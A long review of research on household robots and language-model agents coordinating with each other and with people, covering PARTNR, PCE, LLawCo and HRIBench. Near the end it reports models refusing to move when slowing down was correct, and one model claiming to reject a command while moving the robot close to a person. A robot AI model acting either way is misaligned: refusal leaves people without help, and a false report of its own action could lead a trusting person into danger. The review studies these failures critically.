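On the test set, a person working with the fine-tuned robot finished 14 percent sooner than a person alone. Chang and colleagues write that robots slowed people down on this set too, but their figures contradict this for the 8B model. For the 70B model, the difference of about 140 steps is small enough to be due to chance.

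It isn't clear why the result changed. The pairs with the 8B model took about the same time on both sets, while people working alone needed 29 percent more steps on the test tasks. The test tasks seem to be harder, and help may be more useful on harder tasks. Differences between the people who did each set could also matter. Taken together, the two sets don't clearly show whether the 8B model helps or hinders.

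 The large model never saved people time on either set.

### How people hide a robot's mistakes

Success rates in the validation trial ranged only from 91 to 93 percent. When the partner was a simulated human, the same two models succeeded in only 73 and 70 percent of the tasks. Chang and colleagues explain that people adapt to the robot's mistakes, while the language model simulating a human can't recover from them.

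When the partner is a person, the success rate is a very poor measure of the robot's ability, because the person can correct its mistakes. If the robot puts the ball on a shelf instead of in the toy box, a person who notices will move the ball and carry on. People working alone succeed about 93 percent of the time, so a person paired with a robot that did nothing would presumably succeed about as often. The robot's mistakes show up instead as lost time and extra work.

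The rules of the trial also raised the success rate. People had up to three tries at each task, and after a failure the software told them what had gone wrong. The researchers then counted the best try. If someone had a 59 percent chance of success on each try, and the tries were independent, three tries would be enough to reach 93 percent:

1 − (1 − 0.59)³ ≈ 0.93

The success rate on the first try may have been much higher than 59 percent. But the 93 percent isn't directly comparable with the success rate of two language models that get a single attempt and no feedback. The step counts also come from the selected try, so some people already knew where the cups were.

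### Why the faster model did better

The 8B and 70B models needed almost the same number of steps with a simulated human partner (3,229 and 3,295), but when the partner was a real person, pairs with the 8B model needed 19 percent fewer steps than pairs with the 70B model.

Response time is the likely reason. The 70B model took an average of 4.55 seconds over each decision and the 8B model 0.53 seconds. In the automated tests, they made about 15 and 13 decisions per task, which comes to 69 seconds of thinking for the large model and 7 for the small one. People usually spent only three to five minutes on a task. (The large model ran on more hardware in the human trial, so the real delay may have been shorter.)

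The automated tests don't count planning time as simulation steps, so a slow planner has no disadvantage there. But a person keeps moving while the robot plans, and may already be holding a cup by the time the robot sets off to get it.

The test set supports this explanation. In the automated runs, the 8B model succeeded 51 percent of the time, against 63 percent for the larger model. When a person worked with either model, the pair succeeded 87 percent of the time, but pairs with the 8B model were 17 percent faster. People could correct a model's bad decisions but couldn't recover the time lost to slow ones. Fine-tuning may also have changed how the 8B model behaved, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of speed. Researchers could check this by adding an artificial delay to the 8B model.

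Working with a slow robot shouldn't take a person longer than working alone, since the person could ignore it. People must have lost time to it in some other way, perhaps by waiting for it, checking its work or looking for something it had moved. On the validation tasks, pairs with the 8B model picked up their first object after 2,165 steps, compared with 2,459 for people working alone, but they finished later. Most of their trouble therefore came after the first pickup, when the partners had to keep track of what was left to do.

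### When the helper did help

Several smaller trials had better results. In the Watch-And-Help test, where a helper first infers the goal from a demonstration, six people did 30 tasks alone as a baseline. Twelve people then did 90 trials with one of three helpers. The helpers ranked in the same order with people as with the program that normally plays the main agent. People also rated, from 1 to 7, how well each helper knew the goal, how helpful it was and how much they would trust it. These ratings agreed with the measured performance.

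People coped better than the program did with a helper that had a random goal. The program kept competing with the helper for the same object. People recognised the conflict, finished the other parts of the job first, and succeeded more often.

*NOPA*, the online version of the test, ran 40 trials with ten people. The helpers again ranked in the same order. The best helper acted cautiously when it was unsure of the goal. If it could tell that the person needed plates but not which table they were for, it handed the plates over instead of guessing. When it had picked up one fork too many, it put the fork back.

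Zhang and colleagues found that people trusted CoELA more and worked with it more effectively when it communicated with them in natural language. Messages between two CoELA agents had made no significant difference. A person may be better than an agent at ignoring useless messages and acting on good ones.

In *Habitat 3.0* (Puig, Undersander and colleagues, 2023), people controlled a human figure while a robot with a learned policy helped them tidy a house. People worked faster with the robots than alone. In tests with simulated humans, the robots had also learned to back away when they were blocking someone's path.

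In another trial, described in *Demonstrating HumanTHOR*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2024) asked people in a virtual-reality version of AI2-THOR to find an object and take it somewhere. A robot searched the same home without touching anything, and sent the person a picture and a short message when it found something useful. The person could decline the suggestion or accept it, which brought up a map.

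| Robot | Success rate | Suggestions accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.8% | – |
| Robot that had to search | 72.9% | 56% |
| Robot that knew where everything was | 91.4% | 90% |

Even the robot that had to search had an advantage, because it recognised every object within 1.5 metres perfectly. The result still shows that a robot can be useful without taking over any of the physical work. Such a robot also can't easily do much damage, since the person can decline a bad suggestion.

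These trials differ from PARTNR in ways that make helping easier. Their tasks mostly involve finding and moving objects, without PARTNR's washing, filling or rules about order. The helpers in Watch-And-Help and NOPA were purpose-built planners, and NOPA's could see the state of the whole apartment. Both tests also measured time in discrete actions, so a helper could presumably think for as long as it needed without delaying the person. PARTNR's robot had to search, interpret an instruction and keep up with a person in real time. The favourable results show that help is possible under easier conditions, so they don't contradict PARTNR's.

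### Vague instructions and busy people

Everyone in the PARTNR trial had a complete instruction and nothing else to do. At home, people leave details out of their instructions, get called away and change their minds. PARTNR can't accommodate a change of mind because its scoring program is fixed before the task starts, so a participant who decided halfway through that the cups belonged in a cabinet would fail the task.

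Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Transforming Monolithic Foundation Models into Embodied Multi-Agent Architectures for Human-Robot Collaboration*, tested real robots in much closer to everyday conditions. For three months, the occupants of a building, who weren't robotics experts, could use the robots freely. The researchers' system, InteractGen, asks a question when an instruction is ambiguous. It also records whether each person is available, and makes a new plan if, say, a delivery's recipient isn't in their usual place.

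InteractGen can also give work to people. If a robot can't operate a printer, the system can ask someone nearby to print the file, and the robot then delivers it. Sun and colleagues report that even simple mobile robots became markedly more useful this way, but their examples are closer to office errands than to housework. Asking for help also complicates scoring, because a robot can succeed more often by handing the hard parts to people, which isn't what most people want from a household robot. A fair test would have to count the work people do for the robot as well as the robot's own work.

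Studies of household robots that ask questions often use simulated people. In *Exploratory, Communicative, and Deployable* (2026), the instruction deliberately leaves out exactly which object the robot should find, and the robot can ask a user played by Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Because this user can't see through the robot's camera, the software sends it written updates on what the robot has come across. A real person in another room wouldn't get these updates and might well give a less useful answer.

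*PACT* (2026), which studies a robot that asks before it helps, gives each simulated person a lasting personality and daily routines. In a user study, participants did better than chance at recognising the same simulated person across different behaviours and at matching behaviours to descriptions of traits. This shows that the characters are consistent, but not that they react as a real person would when a robot repeatedly interrupts them.

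People also need a way to notice misunderstandings. PARTNR's participants could see their partner's view in a small on-screen window, which probably made mistakes easier to catch than in a real house. In *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), forty people worked with an AI system, either as the helper or as the worker, and in half of the pairs the helper could see the worker's area. Household tests could similarly vary whether people can see their partner's view, to measure how much it matters.

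### Can a simulated human stand in for a person?

Most household tests use simulated humans because they cost less than real participants and don't tire. Whether the simulation is good enough depends on what researchers want to find out.

Early evidence is encouraging for using programs in place of people to rank helpers. Helpers ranked in the same order with people as with the program in Watch-And-Help and *NOPA*, and Puig and colleagues concluded that automated tests in Habitat 3.0 gave an indication of how robots would rank with people. *NOPA* also found no significant difference between the best helper's performance with people and with the program, but that comparison covered only ten tasks and could easily have missed a fairly large difference.

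PARTNR's two kinds of trial disagree much more. On the validation tasks, the results for the robot with the prompted 70B model were:

| Measure | With a simulated human | With a person |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 73% | 91% |
| Simulation steps | 3,295 | 4,268 |
| Robot's share of sub-tasks | 60% | 16% |
| Extraneous effort | 21% | 12% |

The robot's share of the work is the most misleading of these figures. In the automated trial, both agents used the same language model and neither lost steps while planning, so they could divide the work fairly evenly. A person gets through most of the job while the robot's planner is still choosing what to do. The 60 percent figure therefore applies to two language models working together, and a person working with the same robot could expect to do 84 percent of the housework. The shares of 52 to 61 percent that Szlatincsán and colleagues found in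 2026 also come from simulated humans, so they too may overstate how much the robot would help a person.

The automated trial also failed to predict which model people would work faster with. It showed almost no difference in speed on the validation tasks and a slight advantage for the 70B model on the test tasks, but people were much faster with the 8B model on both. Automated rankings may match human results only when all the helpers respond equally quickly.

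Simulated humans are too rigid as well as too slow. In Overcooked, training an agent with a human model helped less when its partner was a real person than when it was a simulated player. Carroll and colleagues suspect that people learned the odd habits of agents trained without that model and worked around them, which the simulated player couldn't do. People did something similar with the misguided helper in Watch-And-Help and the error-prone robot in PARTNR. Tests with simulated partners are therefore likely to overstate how often a bad robot makes a task fail, and to miss the effort people put into preventing that failure.

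The problem extends beyond housework. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) compared simulated users with real ones from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria on customer-service tasks, and concluded that the simulated users were unreliable substitutes. One response is to make simulated users more varied. *CollabBench* (2026), for instance, uses 30 player profiles with different personalities in cooperative games.

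Timing probably accounts for much of the gap in PARTNR, and giving the simulated human more personality wouldn't fix it. A simpler improvement would be to keep the simulated human working at a person's pace while the robot's planner is still running. Researchers could check the result against the step counts and work shares that Chang and colleagues recorded with real people.

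## What makes agents coordinate better?

Researchers have designed remedies for most of the failures described so far, from making agents agree on a plan to retraining the planning model. Many of these remedies build on CoELA, whose agents draft a message and then decide whether it is worth sending, or on PARTNR's loop of reasoning and acting.

### When the agents' plans clash

CoELA agents plan one action at a time. Two of them may carry objects across the house one by one, although it would be quicker for one agent to fill a basket while the other searches the remaining rooms. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *CaPo*, had the agents work out a longer plan together:

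1. The software picks one agent at random to draft a plan that divides the job into parts and gives each part to an agent.
2. The other agent comments on the draft, using what it has seen of the house.
3. The first agent rewrites the plan. This continues until they agree or have had three rounds of discussion.
4. Each agent chooses actions that fit its part of the plan.
5. When an agent finds an object they need or finishes a part of the job, the first agent updates the plan and they discuss it again.

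Of the three planning steps, revising the plan during the task helps most. With GPT-3.5 on TDW-MAT, where the agents carry ten objects to a bed, pairs without a plan delivered 73 percent of the objects. A fixed plan drafted by one agent raised this to 74 percent, discussing the plan before starting raised it to 77, and revising it along the way raised it to 84. This makes sense because at the start neither agent knows where most of the objects are.

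*Collaborative Tree Search for Enhancing Embodied Multi-Agent Collaboration* (Zu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) introduces CoTS, a system in which agents compare several plans, whereas CaPo improves one plan at a time. CoTS uses a version of Monte Carlo tree search, a method best known from game-playing programs. The search starts from the current situation and branches into possible next moves for the pair. One branch might send the robot to the kitchen and the human figure to the bedroom, while another sends both to the kitchen. In a standard search, the program repeatedly picks a promising branch, extends it, estimates how well it would turn out, and uses the estimate to update the scores of the earlier moves. In CoTS, the agents discuss plans within the tree, and a language model helps score them. A separate module tracks the agents' progress and decides when the plan needs to change, so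 they don't drop a good plan at every small surprise.

### When agents act on guesses

A carefully discussed plan can still fail if it depends on a wrong guess about a room nobody has searched. REVECA, an earlier system from the group that built PCE, deals with one common case, in which a partner has already made the plan pointless, for example by taking the object. Before acting, an agent uses its partner's movements to check whether this may have happened. When choosing what to do, it also considers how close each agent is to an object.

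PCE, which Seo and colleagues introduced in February 2026, handles guesses more generally. Its name stands for its three parts, each of which uses a language model:

- The planner proposes an action and writes out its reasoning, which usually contains guesses, such as that the kitchen will have food.
- The composer picks out the guesses that affect the choice and arranges them in a tree. Each guess splits the tree into a branch where it is true and a branch where it is false, up to three guesses deep. Each branch ends in a suitable action, which can be a message. The composer can also add guesses that the planner missed.
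- The evaluator scores every branch, and the agent takes the action at the end of the best one.

The score is

score = likelihood × gain − λ × cost

Likelihood is the estimated probability that the guesses along the branch are right, and gain is how much the action would help if they are. Cost depends on the walking distance or the length of the message, and λ sets how much cost matters. Seo and colleagues used λ = 1.

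Suppose a robot in the living room needs a cupcake. With invented numbers, its tree might look like this:

| Situation | Action | Likelihood | Gain | Cost | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The cupcake is in the kitchen | Walk to the kitchen | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| It isn't, but the partner has seen it | Ask the partner | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.05 | 0.16 |
| It isn't, and the partner hasn't seen it | Search the bedroom | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.10 | 0.06 |

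The robot asks, even though the cupcake is most likely in the kitchen, because the kitchen is far away and asking carries only a small penalty. If the kitchen were next door, with a penalty of 0.10 for walking there, going would score 0.30 and the robot would go without asking.

The formula scores each branch separately, so PCE may undervalue questions that would be useful in several situations. For example, if the cupcake is in the kitchen, the partner might also have seen it, and then asking would help, but the score for asking counts only the second row.

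The estimates are also rough. Four experts scored the same branches from 1 to 5, and the evaluator's scores differed from theirs by an average of 0.91 points for likelihood, 1.10 for gain and 0.88 for cost. If the experts had used all five scores equally often, an evaluator that always answered 3 would have been off by an average of only 1.2 points, so the agreement looks weaker than the strong alignment Seo and colleagues report.

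### Five methods on the same tasks

Seo and colleagues also ran PCE and four other methods on the same tasks with the same language models. These are the results for pairs of agents using GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024:

| Method | C-WAH: steps | Messages | Tokens | TDW-MAT: objects delivered | Messages | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCE | 42.8 | 1.7 | 44,354 | 87.5% | 3.6 | 197,807 |
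| REVECA | 46.8 | 6.0 | 46,312 | 81.3% | 43.8 | 185,454 |
| CoELA | 60.4 | 9.9 | 55,467 | 62.5% | 13.3 | 113,059 |
| CaPo | 60.8 | 8.7 | 41,702 | 73.3% | 70.8 | 281,405 |
| CoTS | 64.0 | 10.2 | 44,628 | 75.0% | 108.9 | 411,392 |

With two other small models, the steps on C-WAH and the share of objects delivered on TDW-MAT were:

| Method | GPT-OSS-20B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|
| PCE | 49.6, 81.3% | 59.2, 70.8% |
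| REVECA | 53.9, 73.3% | 62.6, 52.1% |
| CoELA | 72.7, 55.0% | 77.2, 45.8% |
| CaPo | 68.3, 65.4% | 75.9, 67.5% |
| CoTS | 65.3, 59.2% | 72.3, 63.3% |

PCE came first in all six comparisons. It sent far fewer messages than most of the others, but it didn't always use less computation. On TDW-MAT with GPT-4o mini, it used 75 percent more tokens than CoELA, because it builds and scores the tree in text that it doesn't send to its partner.

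CaPo and CoTS delivered more objects than CoELA with every model on TDW-MAT, but they did no better than CoELA on C-WAH with GPT-4o mini. A long plan may be more useful in TDW-MAT, where there are ten objects to move and baskets to fill. Discussion also uses a relatively large share of the steps in C-WAH, where every message takes one. CaPo's 8.7 messages were about a seventh of its 60.8 steps.

C-WAH has only ten test tasks, and Seo and colleagues give no margins of error. If the gap between two methods varied from task to task with a standard deviation of 15 steps (an invented but plausible figure), the margin of error for the average gap would be about 11 steps either way. PCE's 18-step lead over CoELA would then be convincing, but its 4-step lead over REVECA could easily be chance. The paper must have run each task more than once, since ten whole numbers can't average to 42.76. Repeated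 runs even out the model's randomness, but the results still cover only ten tasks.

On TDW-MAT's 24 tasks, PCE led REVECA by 6, 8 and 19 percentage points with the three models. Given the results of both tests, PCE is probably better than REVECA, but the size of its advantage is unclear.

PCE's sensitivity to its settings is another reason for caution about small differences on C-WAH. The agent normally remembers the last three messages. When Seo and colleagues changed this to two or four, the agent took about 49.5 steps instead of 42.8. It seems unlikely that three messages are so much better than both two and four, so some of the difference is probably due to chance or to a setting that happened to suit these tasks.

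Most of PCE's lead over CoELA comes from its planner. The planner alone, without the composer and evaluator, took 46.7 steps, 13.7 fewer than CoELA. Adding the tree of guesses saved only about 4 more steps and used two-thirds more tokens. The planner's prompt probably explains much of the 13.7-step lead. It includes each agent's distance from each object and an instruction to leave alone anything the partner has probably done. Those two additions would be the easiest place to start for someone building a household robot.

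### When agents keep making the same mistakes

PCE makes each decision separately, so an agent that misjudges its partner can repeat the mistake. *LLawCo* (Zhou, Gan and Cherian, 2026) trains agents to learn from their failures. The model attempts a set of training tasks, then reads the record of each failed attempt and writes down what went wrong. In one case, an agent repeatedly asked its partner to put objects on the table but never picked any up itself. The model condenses these explanations into at most five "laws" of cooperation, such as keeping an accurate record of where objects are.

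Next, the model selects the successful attempts that follow the laws. For each action in these attempts, it writes a reason that refers to the most relevant law. The researchers fine-tune the model on these reasons and actions, and keep the laws in its prompt afterwards. The agent learns entirely from its own attempts, without help from a stronger model.

Zhou and colleagues tested LLawCo on PARTNR-Dialog, their version of PARTNR in which agents can send messages. The table compares it with silent agents and with agents that can talk but have no laws, showing success rates and simulation steps:

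| Model | Silent | Talking, no laws | LLawCo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62%, 3,606 | 49%, 3,671 | 57%, 3,456 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 73%, 3,295 | 70%, 3,158 | 75%, 2,527 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 59%, 3,547 | 60%, 3,283 | 61%, 2,742 |
| Qwen3 14B | 64%, 2,563 | 70%, 3,519 | 74%, 2,132 |

The 4.5 percentage point gain that the paper highlights is an average over talking agents without laws. Compared with silent agents, the average gain is only about 2 points, and the smallest model did better without communication. Gains of 2 points on 1,000 tasks could be due to chance, though Qwen's gain of 10 points is too large for that. The time savings are more consistent, with the three larger models needing 17 to 23 percent fewer steps with LLawCo than in silence.

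The table also shows that talking without laws hurt both Llama models but raised Qwen's success rate by 6 points, so messages in PARTNR don't always do the harm that Dongre and Hakkani-Tür found.

Agents may not need to discover the laws themselves. With Qwen, training on laws that people had written gave a success rate of 73 percent, against 74 percent for the learned ones. Fine-tuning without laws gave 67 percent, and using the learned laws without fine-tuning gave 69 percent, so both the laws and the fine-tuning seem to matter. The number of laws also mattered, with success falling to 68 percent with three laws and 67 percent with ten.

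The laws change what agents do. In 100 test situations from TDW-MAT, the model chose to send a message 55 percent of the time without laws and 92 percent with LLawCo. When a law about acting immediately replaced one about starting with a plan, the figure fell to 19 percent. A household could change the laws of a robot that talks too much. But people would need to check the learned laws, because a habit that helps finish tasks in a simulator may be unwelcome at home.

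### When planning takes too long

An agent's decision is less useful if its partner has moved on before the agent makes it. To speed up decisions, PARTNR trained a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, to copy the decisions of the much larger Llama 3.1 70B.

The developers ran the large model on the 2,000 checked training tasks and kept 1,226 successful attempts. If the agents finished a task and then undid part of it, the developers cut the record at the moment of success and added an instruction to stop. They also removed failed actions, which left 15,889 examples. Each example pairs the state of the house and both agents' earlier actions with the robot's next action. The small model learned to predict that action without the large model's written reasoning. Training adjusted only a small set of added weights and took about a day on four graphics processors.

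The fine-tuned model makes decisions 8.6 times faster than the large one. The table compares it with the large model and with the same small model before fine-tuning. In every case the large model controlled the human figure.

| Robot's planner | Validation: success | Steps | Planner calls | Test: success | Steps | Planner calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70B | 73% | 3,295 | 15.2 | 63% | 3,353 | 17.4 |
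| 8B | 64% | 3,699 | 23.2 | 51% | 4,101 | 27.7 |
| 8B, fine-tuned | 70% | 3,229 | 12.9 | 51% | 3,461 | 14.7 |

On the validation tasks, the fine-tuned model nearly matched the large one. On the test tasks, it was 12 points behind and succeeded no more often than before fine-tuning. Both sets use houses that don't appear in training, so unfamiliar houses alone can't explain the difference. Fine-tuning made the model more efficient on both sets, cutting decisions by almost half and steps by about 13 to 16 percent.

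The developers also trained the small model on plans from a program that could read the scoring conditions, but this didn't help. The small model then succeeded on only 63 percent of the validation tasks. The program had information that the small model didn't, so the program's choices may have been hard to learn from. Showing the large model a record of a similar successful task didn't improve on its usual prompt either.

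This kind of fine-tuning copies the large model's behavior, good or bad, so it can't be expected to fix poor coordination. Its main benefit is speed, which mattered a great deal to the people who worked with the robot.

### Catching a failure before it happens

All these methods try to make good decisions more likely in advance. Yang and colleagues, in the March 2026 work on resource-gathering games, added a check while the agents are working. Their method, COOP²-Repair, looks at the agents' plans before they act and groups together the agents that are pursuing the same task. It then estimates whether each group will meet four kinds of requirement:

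- being in the right place
- acting at the right time
- having enough capable agents
- having the necessary tools and materials

In one game, for example, two agents must stand next to a piece of coal with wooden pickaxes and collect it at the same time. If one of them has no pickaxe, the software opens a conversation between them and states which task is at risk of failing and why. The agents revise their plans and can bring in other agents. The software waits a while before interrupting them about the same task again.

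In a household version, the software might detect that the robot is about to shelve a cup that the human figure hasn't washed. It would interrupt only the agents involved, and only when it predicted a problem, which should avoid much of the unnecessary communication seen in PARTNR.

The evidence is thin so far. Yang and colleagues report better success and fewer broken requirements, but they illustrate the method with a single run by three GPT-5.4-mini agents and give no table comparing results with and without it. In that run, the agents kept gathering wood after they had enough to make tools. After the first interruption, which came at that point, they made tools and collected stone and coal, but they might have done so anyway. The method also relies on simple estimates based on the game's known rules, and a home has no complete list of rules.

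### Does a stronger model make these methods unnecessary?

Some results suggest that help with planning matters less when the underlying model is stronger. CaPo delivered 16.7 percent more objects than CoELA on TDW-MAT when both used GPT-3.5, but only 4.7 percent more when both used GPT-4, presumably because GPT-4 can make sensible plans with less help.

In Yang and colleagues' gathering game, three GPT-5.4 agents even did worse with a leader, scoring an average of 267 points compared with 809 when they worked independently. Discussion used up some of the limited time, but that doesn't fully explain the drop, because the score per step also halved. The agents with a leader did make fewer attempts without the right tools. In teams of six, a leader raised the average score of the weaker GPT-5.4-mini from 87 to 142, though scores varied widely between runs. In teams of three, the same model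 did worse with a leader.

The results for PCE suggest the opposite. Seo and colleagues tested it with three sizes of Gemma 3, from 4 to 27 billion parameters, and with GPT-OSS-20B at three levels of reasoning effort. PCE finished faster than the planner alone at every size and level. LLawCo's results suggest that some methods even need a fairly capable model, since the smallest model tested couldn't make good use of messages with or without laws.

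However, all the models in the PCE comparison are far weaker than the best models of late 2026. The strongest models already completed more than nine in ten jobs in Yin and colleagues' version of C-WAH, so no method could raise the success rate much there. But stronger models alone may not solve every coordination problem. On CoCoBench, two of the strongest models were worse than small ones at dividing independent work, and it is still unclear why.

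An agent with a strong model probably doesn't need a formal debate to divide up a simple chore. But it still has no direct information about a room that only its partner has visited, so it has to decide whether to look, ask or guess. Methods that help with this decision seem more likely to remain useful than methods that improve its planning.

### Do the gains carry over to unfamiliar partners?

Most of these results come from pairs of agents that use the same method. This matters most for CaPo and CoTS, because a partner that doesn't follow the procedure can't take part in the discussion.

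Liu, Zhou and colleagues tested this by pairing a CaPo agent with a conventional search-based planner, so that the CaPo agent had to make and update its plan alone. On C-WAH with GPT-4, two CaPo agents took 51 steps and two CoELA agents took 57. When each was paired with the conventional planner instead, CaPo took 57 steps and CoELA took 59. CaPo's lead shrank from six steps to two, which means very little with only ten tasks.

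CoTS needs one partner to be the planner. Zu and colleagues considered this role difficult and time-consuming for people, so they gave it to GPT-4 in their trial with human partners. A robot that always plans may suit some households, but it leaves the person to follow or reject its plans.

PCE should adapt more easily, because the agent builds its tree privately and its partner only has to answer an occasional question. Twelve people worked with three versions of it on C-WAH tasks. They took an average of 72 steps with the normal version, 76 with one that never sent messages, and 114 with one that sent a message before every physical action. People trusted the normal version more than the silent one and found it more useful than the talkative one. The small difference between the normal and silent versions could be chance, but the trial is good evidence that constant messages slow people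 down.

*DynaHMRC* (Yu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) presents a system for teams whose members or goals change during a job. The robots describe their abilities, propose how to divide the work, bid to lead, and elect a leader. In one example, they have to fetch an apple after they have started looking for a phone. Yu and colleagues report more successes and fewer steps than with other methods. Introductions are a sensible way to learn what a new teammate can do, but every robot in the team follows the same procedure, which a visitor or a robot from another manufacturer might not.

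A harder test would pair agents that use different methods, such as a PCE robot with a partner trained by LLawCo, and compare each mixed pair with two copies of the same agent. TDW-MAT would be a convenient benchmark to start with, since researchers have already tested both methods on it.

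## How much do results from simulated homes say about real ones?

Most of the methods compared so far ran on simulated bodies that rarely failed to carry out the planner's instructions, which removes much of what makes housework hard for a robot.

PARTNR gave an early measure of how much this matters. In 2024, Chang and colleagues ran the same tasks while taking away the simulator's help in stages. Each run used two separate planners, both Llama 3.1 70B:

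| Skills | Source of the world graph | Success rate | Percent complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | Simulator | 73% | 86% |
| Learned | Simulator | 57% | 76% |
| Learned | The agents' own cameras | 30% | 56% |

Learned skills sometimes failed to pick up an object or explored only part of a room, and the planners struggled to recover. When the world graph came from the cameras, it also contained mistakes, such as shelves labelled as tables or a living-room table listed in the bedroom. The planners read only text, so they couldn't look at the room to check.

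The averages imply that failed attempts met about 48 percent of the sub-goals in the first run, 44 percent in the second and 37 percent in the third. So even with the least help, a typical failed attempt completed part of the task.

These results are old, and newer planners that can process images might catch more of the errors. The 30 percent figure isn't an estimate for a real robot, because the simulator still made grasping easier. The runs also don't show that coordination itself got worse, because Chang and colleagues didn't report results for a lone agent or a centralised pair with learned skills, and the performance of either might have dropped just as much.

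### When one partner drops the cup

The toys-and-cups job takes at least 12 pick-ups and put-downs, two for each toy and four for each cup, which goes to the sink and then to the shelf. If each action works 95 percent of the time, independently of the others, all 12 succeed in only 54 percent of attempts without retries. With one retry after each failure, that rises to 97 percent. Noticing a failure and trying again can therefore raise the success rate more than a slightly better grip.

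Failed actions are harder to recover from when the robot has a partner. Suppose the simulated human sees the robot reach for the second cup and goes to the sink to wash the first. The robot's grasp fails, and the cup rolls under the couch. The human's plan still has the robot bringing the cup, so the human waits at the sink. If the human goes looking for the cup, it may go to the coffee table because its world graph still places the cup there. To repair the plan, the robot has to notice the failure and find the cup, and the human has to learn about the delay.

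This could weaken some of the remedies that work in simulation. For example, PCE's prompt tells an agent to leave alone anything its partner has probably done. That is good advice when the partner nearly always gets the cup it reaches for, but an agent with an unreliable partner should check more often.

### Is coordination the bottleneck?

On CoCoBench, agents did just as well without camera images. Chen and colleagues ran four models on 240 tasks and found an average success rate of 42.3 percent without images and 40.6 percent with them. The average coordination score was 0.660 without images and 0.655 with them. Both differences are small enough to be due to chance. Chen and colleagues conclude that the main bottleneck in their test is planning as a team, rather than recognising objects.

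Another explanation is that the agents didn't need the images. At each turn, the software uses the simulator's data to write a menu of possible actions. From an entry such as "pick up the CreditCard", the agent can learn that there is a credit card and what it can do with it. A "find" action then takes the agent to it. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the menu already identifies the relevant objects and actions.

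The two explanations are compatible. Because the menu lists the objects, agents don't have to identify them by sight, so most of the remaining failures probably come from planning. That makes CoCoBench a good test of planning, but it doesn't show that planning would be the main problem in a home, where no software lists the objects. In PARTNR, success fell by nearly half when the agents had to build that list from their own cameras.

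A more informative experiment would limit each agent's menu to objects it had recognised in its own images. Recognition errors could then spread between partners, as happened in MECoBench when one agent mistook a bowl for the wineglass and its partners stopped looking for the real one.

### Working within reach of a person

Most household tests also leave out the difficulties of working physically close to someone. *HRIBench* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026; a different team from MECoBench's) studies these directly. In each of its 13 tasks, the person shows the robot what to do, works alongside it, or interrupts it.

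The main trials are simulated, with one robot arm and computer-generated human movements. The researchers tested three neural networks that turn camera images into arm movements, after training each on 50 examples per task. These are the results for GR00T N1.5, which had the best or joint-best success rate in every role:

| What the person does | Success rate | Timing score | Order score | Safety score |
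|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructs the robot | 53% | 0.463 | 0.667 | 0.993 |
| Works alongside it | 50% | 0.394 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Interrupts it | 10% | 0.276 | 1.000 | 0.735 |

When working alongside a person, the robot often tried to do the right thing but moved too early or too late. When a person interrupted, it often continued with its original plan, which could bring it too close to the person or leave the task in the wrong state. All three networks succeeded in only 10 percent of the interrupted attempts.

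The safety score combines several measures, including collisions, contact with the person and how well the robot recovers from disruption. It therefore doesn't show how often the robot came dangerously close, and some of the drop to 0.735 may reflect poor recovery rather than danger. The researchers also warn against treating their benchmark as a real-world safety evaluation, because the simulator only approximates physical contact.

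A small physical study used GR00T N1.5 to control a real arm. After training on 20 real demonstrations per task, the robot succeeded in 3 of 30 attempts. When it was first trained on matching simulated tasks, it succeeded in 13 of 30, a difference that is unlikely to be chance. So simulated training can help a real robot, but this doesn't mean that simulated scores predict real ones. To test that, researchers would have to run several models on the same tasks in both settings and see whether the rankings match.

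A robot can also be too cautious to be a useful partner. In *How Long Until Your Robot Ignores You?*, Bajrami, Elshamouty and Kraus (2026) tested language models that choose actions for a humanoid. In the main experiment, the models received written commands and made-up sensor readings. One rule limited the robot to 30 percent of its top speed when a person was less than a metre away, and another required it to stop at less than half a metre.

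Each session included 17 requests for too much speed where the right response was to move more slowly. With the full conversation in its prompt, Gemini 2.5 Flash did this about twice per session on average and refused to move the other times. Claude Haiku 4.5 never slowed down in three of its five sessions, but did so 13 to 15 times in each of the other two. A robot that stops whenever its partner comes within a metre would be little help in clearing a table.

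In one case, GPT-4o-mini wrote that it was rejecting a command while it moved the robot at 50 percent speed, with a person 60 centimetres away. A partner who trusted that reply could step into the robot's path.

The three cloud-based models typically took about four to six seconds to respond, similar to the slow planner that delayed people in PARTNR. Bajrami and colleagues recommend having a separate controller, one that doesn't use a language model, enforce fixed limits on distance and speed. The models they tested are small or old by late-2026 standards, so newer ones may refuse less often. But better judgement wouldn't by itself make the replies fast enough to prevent a collision.

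### What robots were doing in real homes by late 2026

The most striking example of two robots sharing a chore is a demonstration by the company Figure, *Helix-02 Bedroom Tidy* (May 2026), in which two of its humanoids tidy a bedroom and make the bed in under two minutes. Figure says that the robots have no shared planner and send no messages, and that each uses its own cameras to watch how the other moves.

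PARTNR barely tests the kind of cooperation needed to make a bed together. Both robots have to handle the same quilt at the same time, and each robot's pull changes what the other should do. Figure's video shows that two robots can do this, but the company doesn't report how many attempts they needed, how often they succeed or whether people had to step in.

Both robots also run the same neural network, so each has a partner that reacts much as it would. The Overcooked trials suggest that making the bed with a person would be a harder test.

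Figure's more informative trial used one robot at a time. In September 2026, the company tested a newer network, Helix 2.5, in 30 rented homes that its robots had never entered. The chores were picking up toys, making a bed and folding towels. The robot succeeded in 237 of 420 attempts, or 56 percent, according to the Chinese news report *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (爱范儿, 2026). A version that was not first trained on a large collection of human behaviour succeeded in 9 percent of attempts.

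According to another Chinese report, 腾讯科技's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”*, an attempt earned no partial credit, and any safety intervention by a person made it a failure. To pass the toy task, the robot had to put away all 13 to 15 toys. Nobody controlled the robot remotely. The homes and objects were new to it, but it had already learned the three chores elsewhere.

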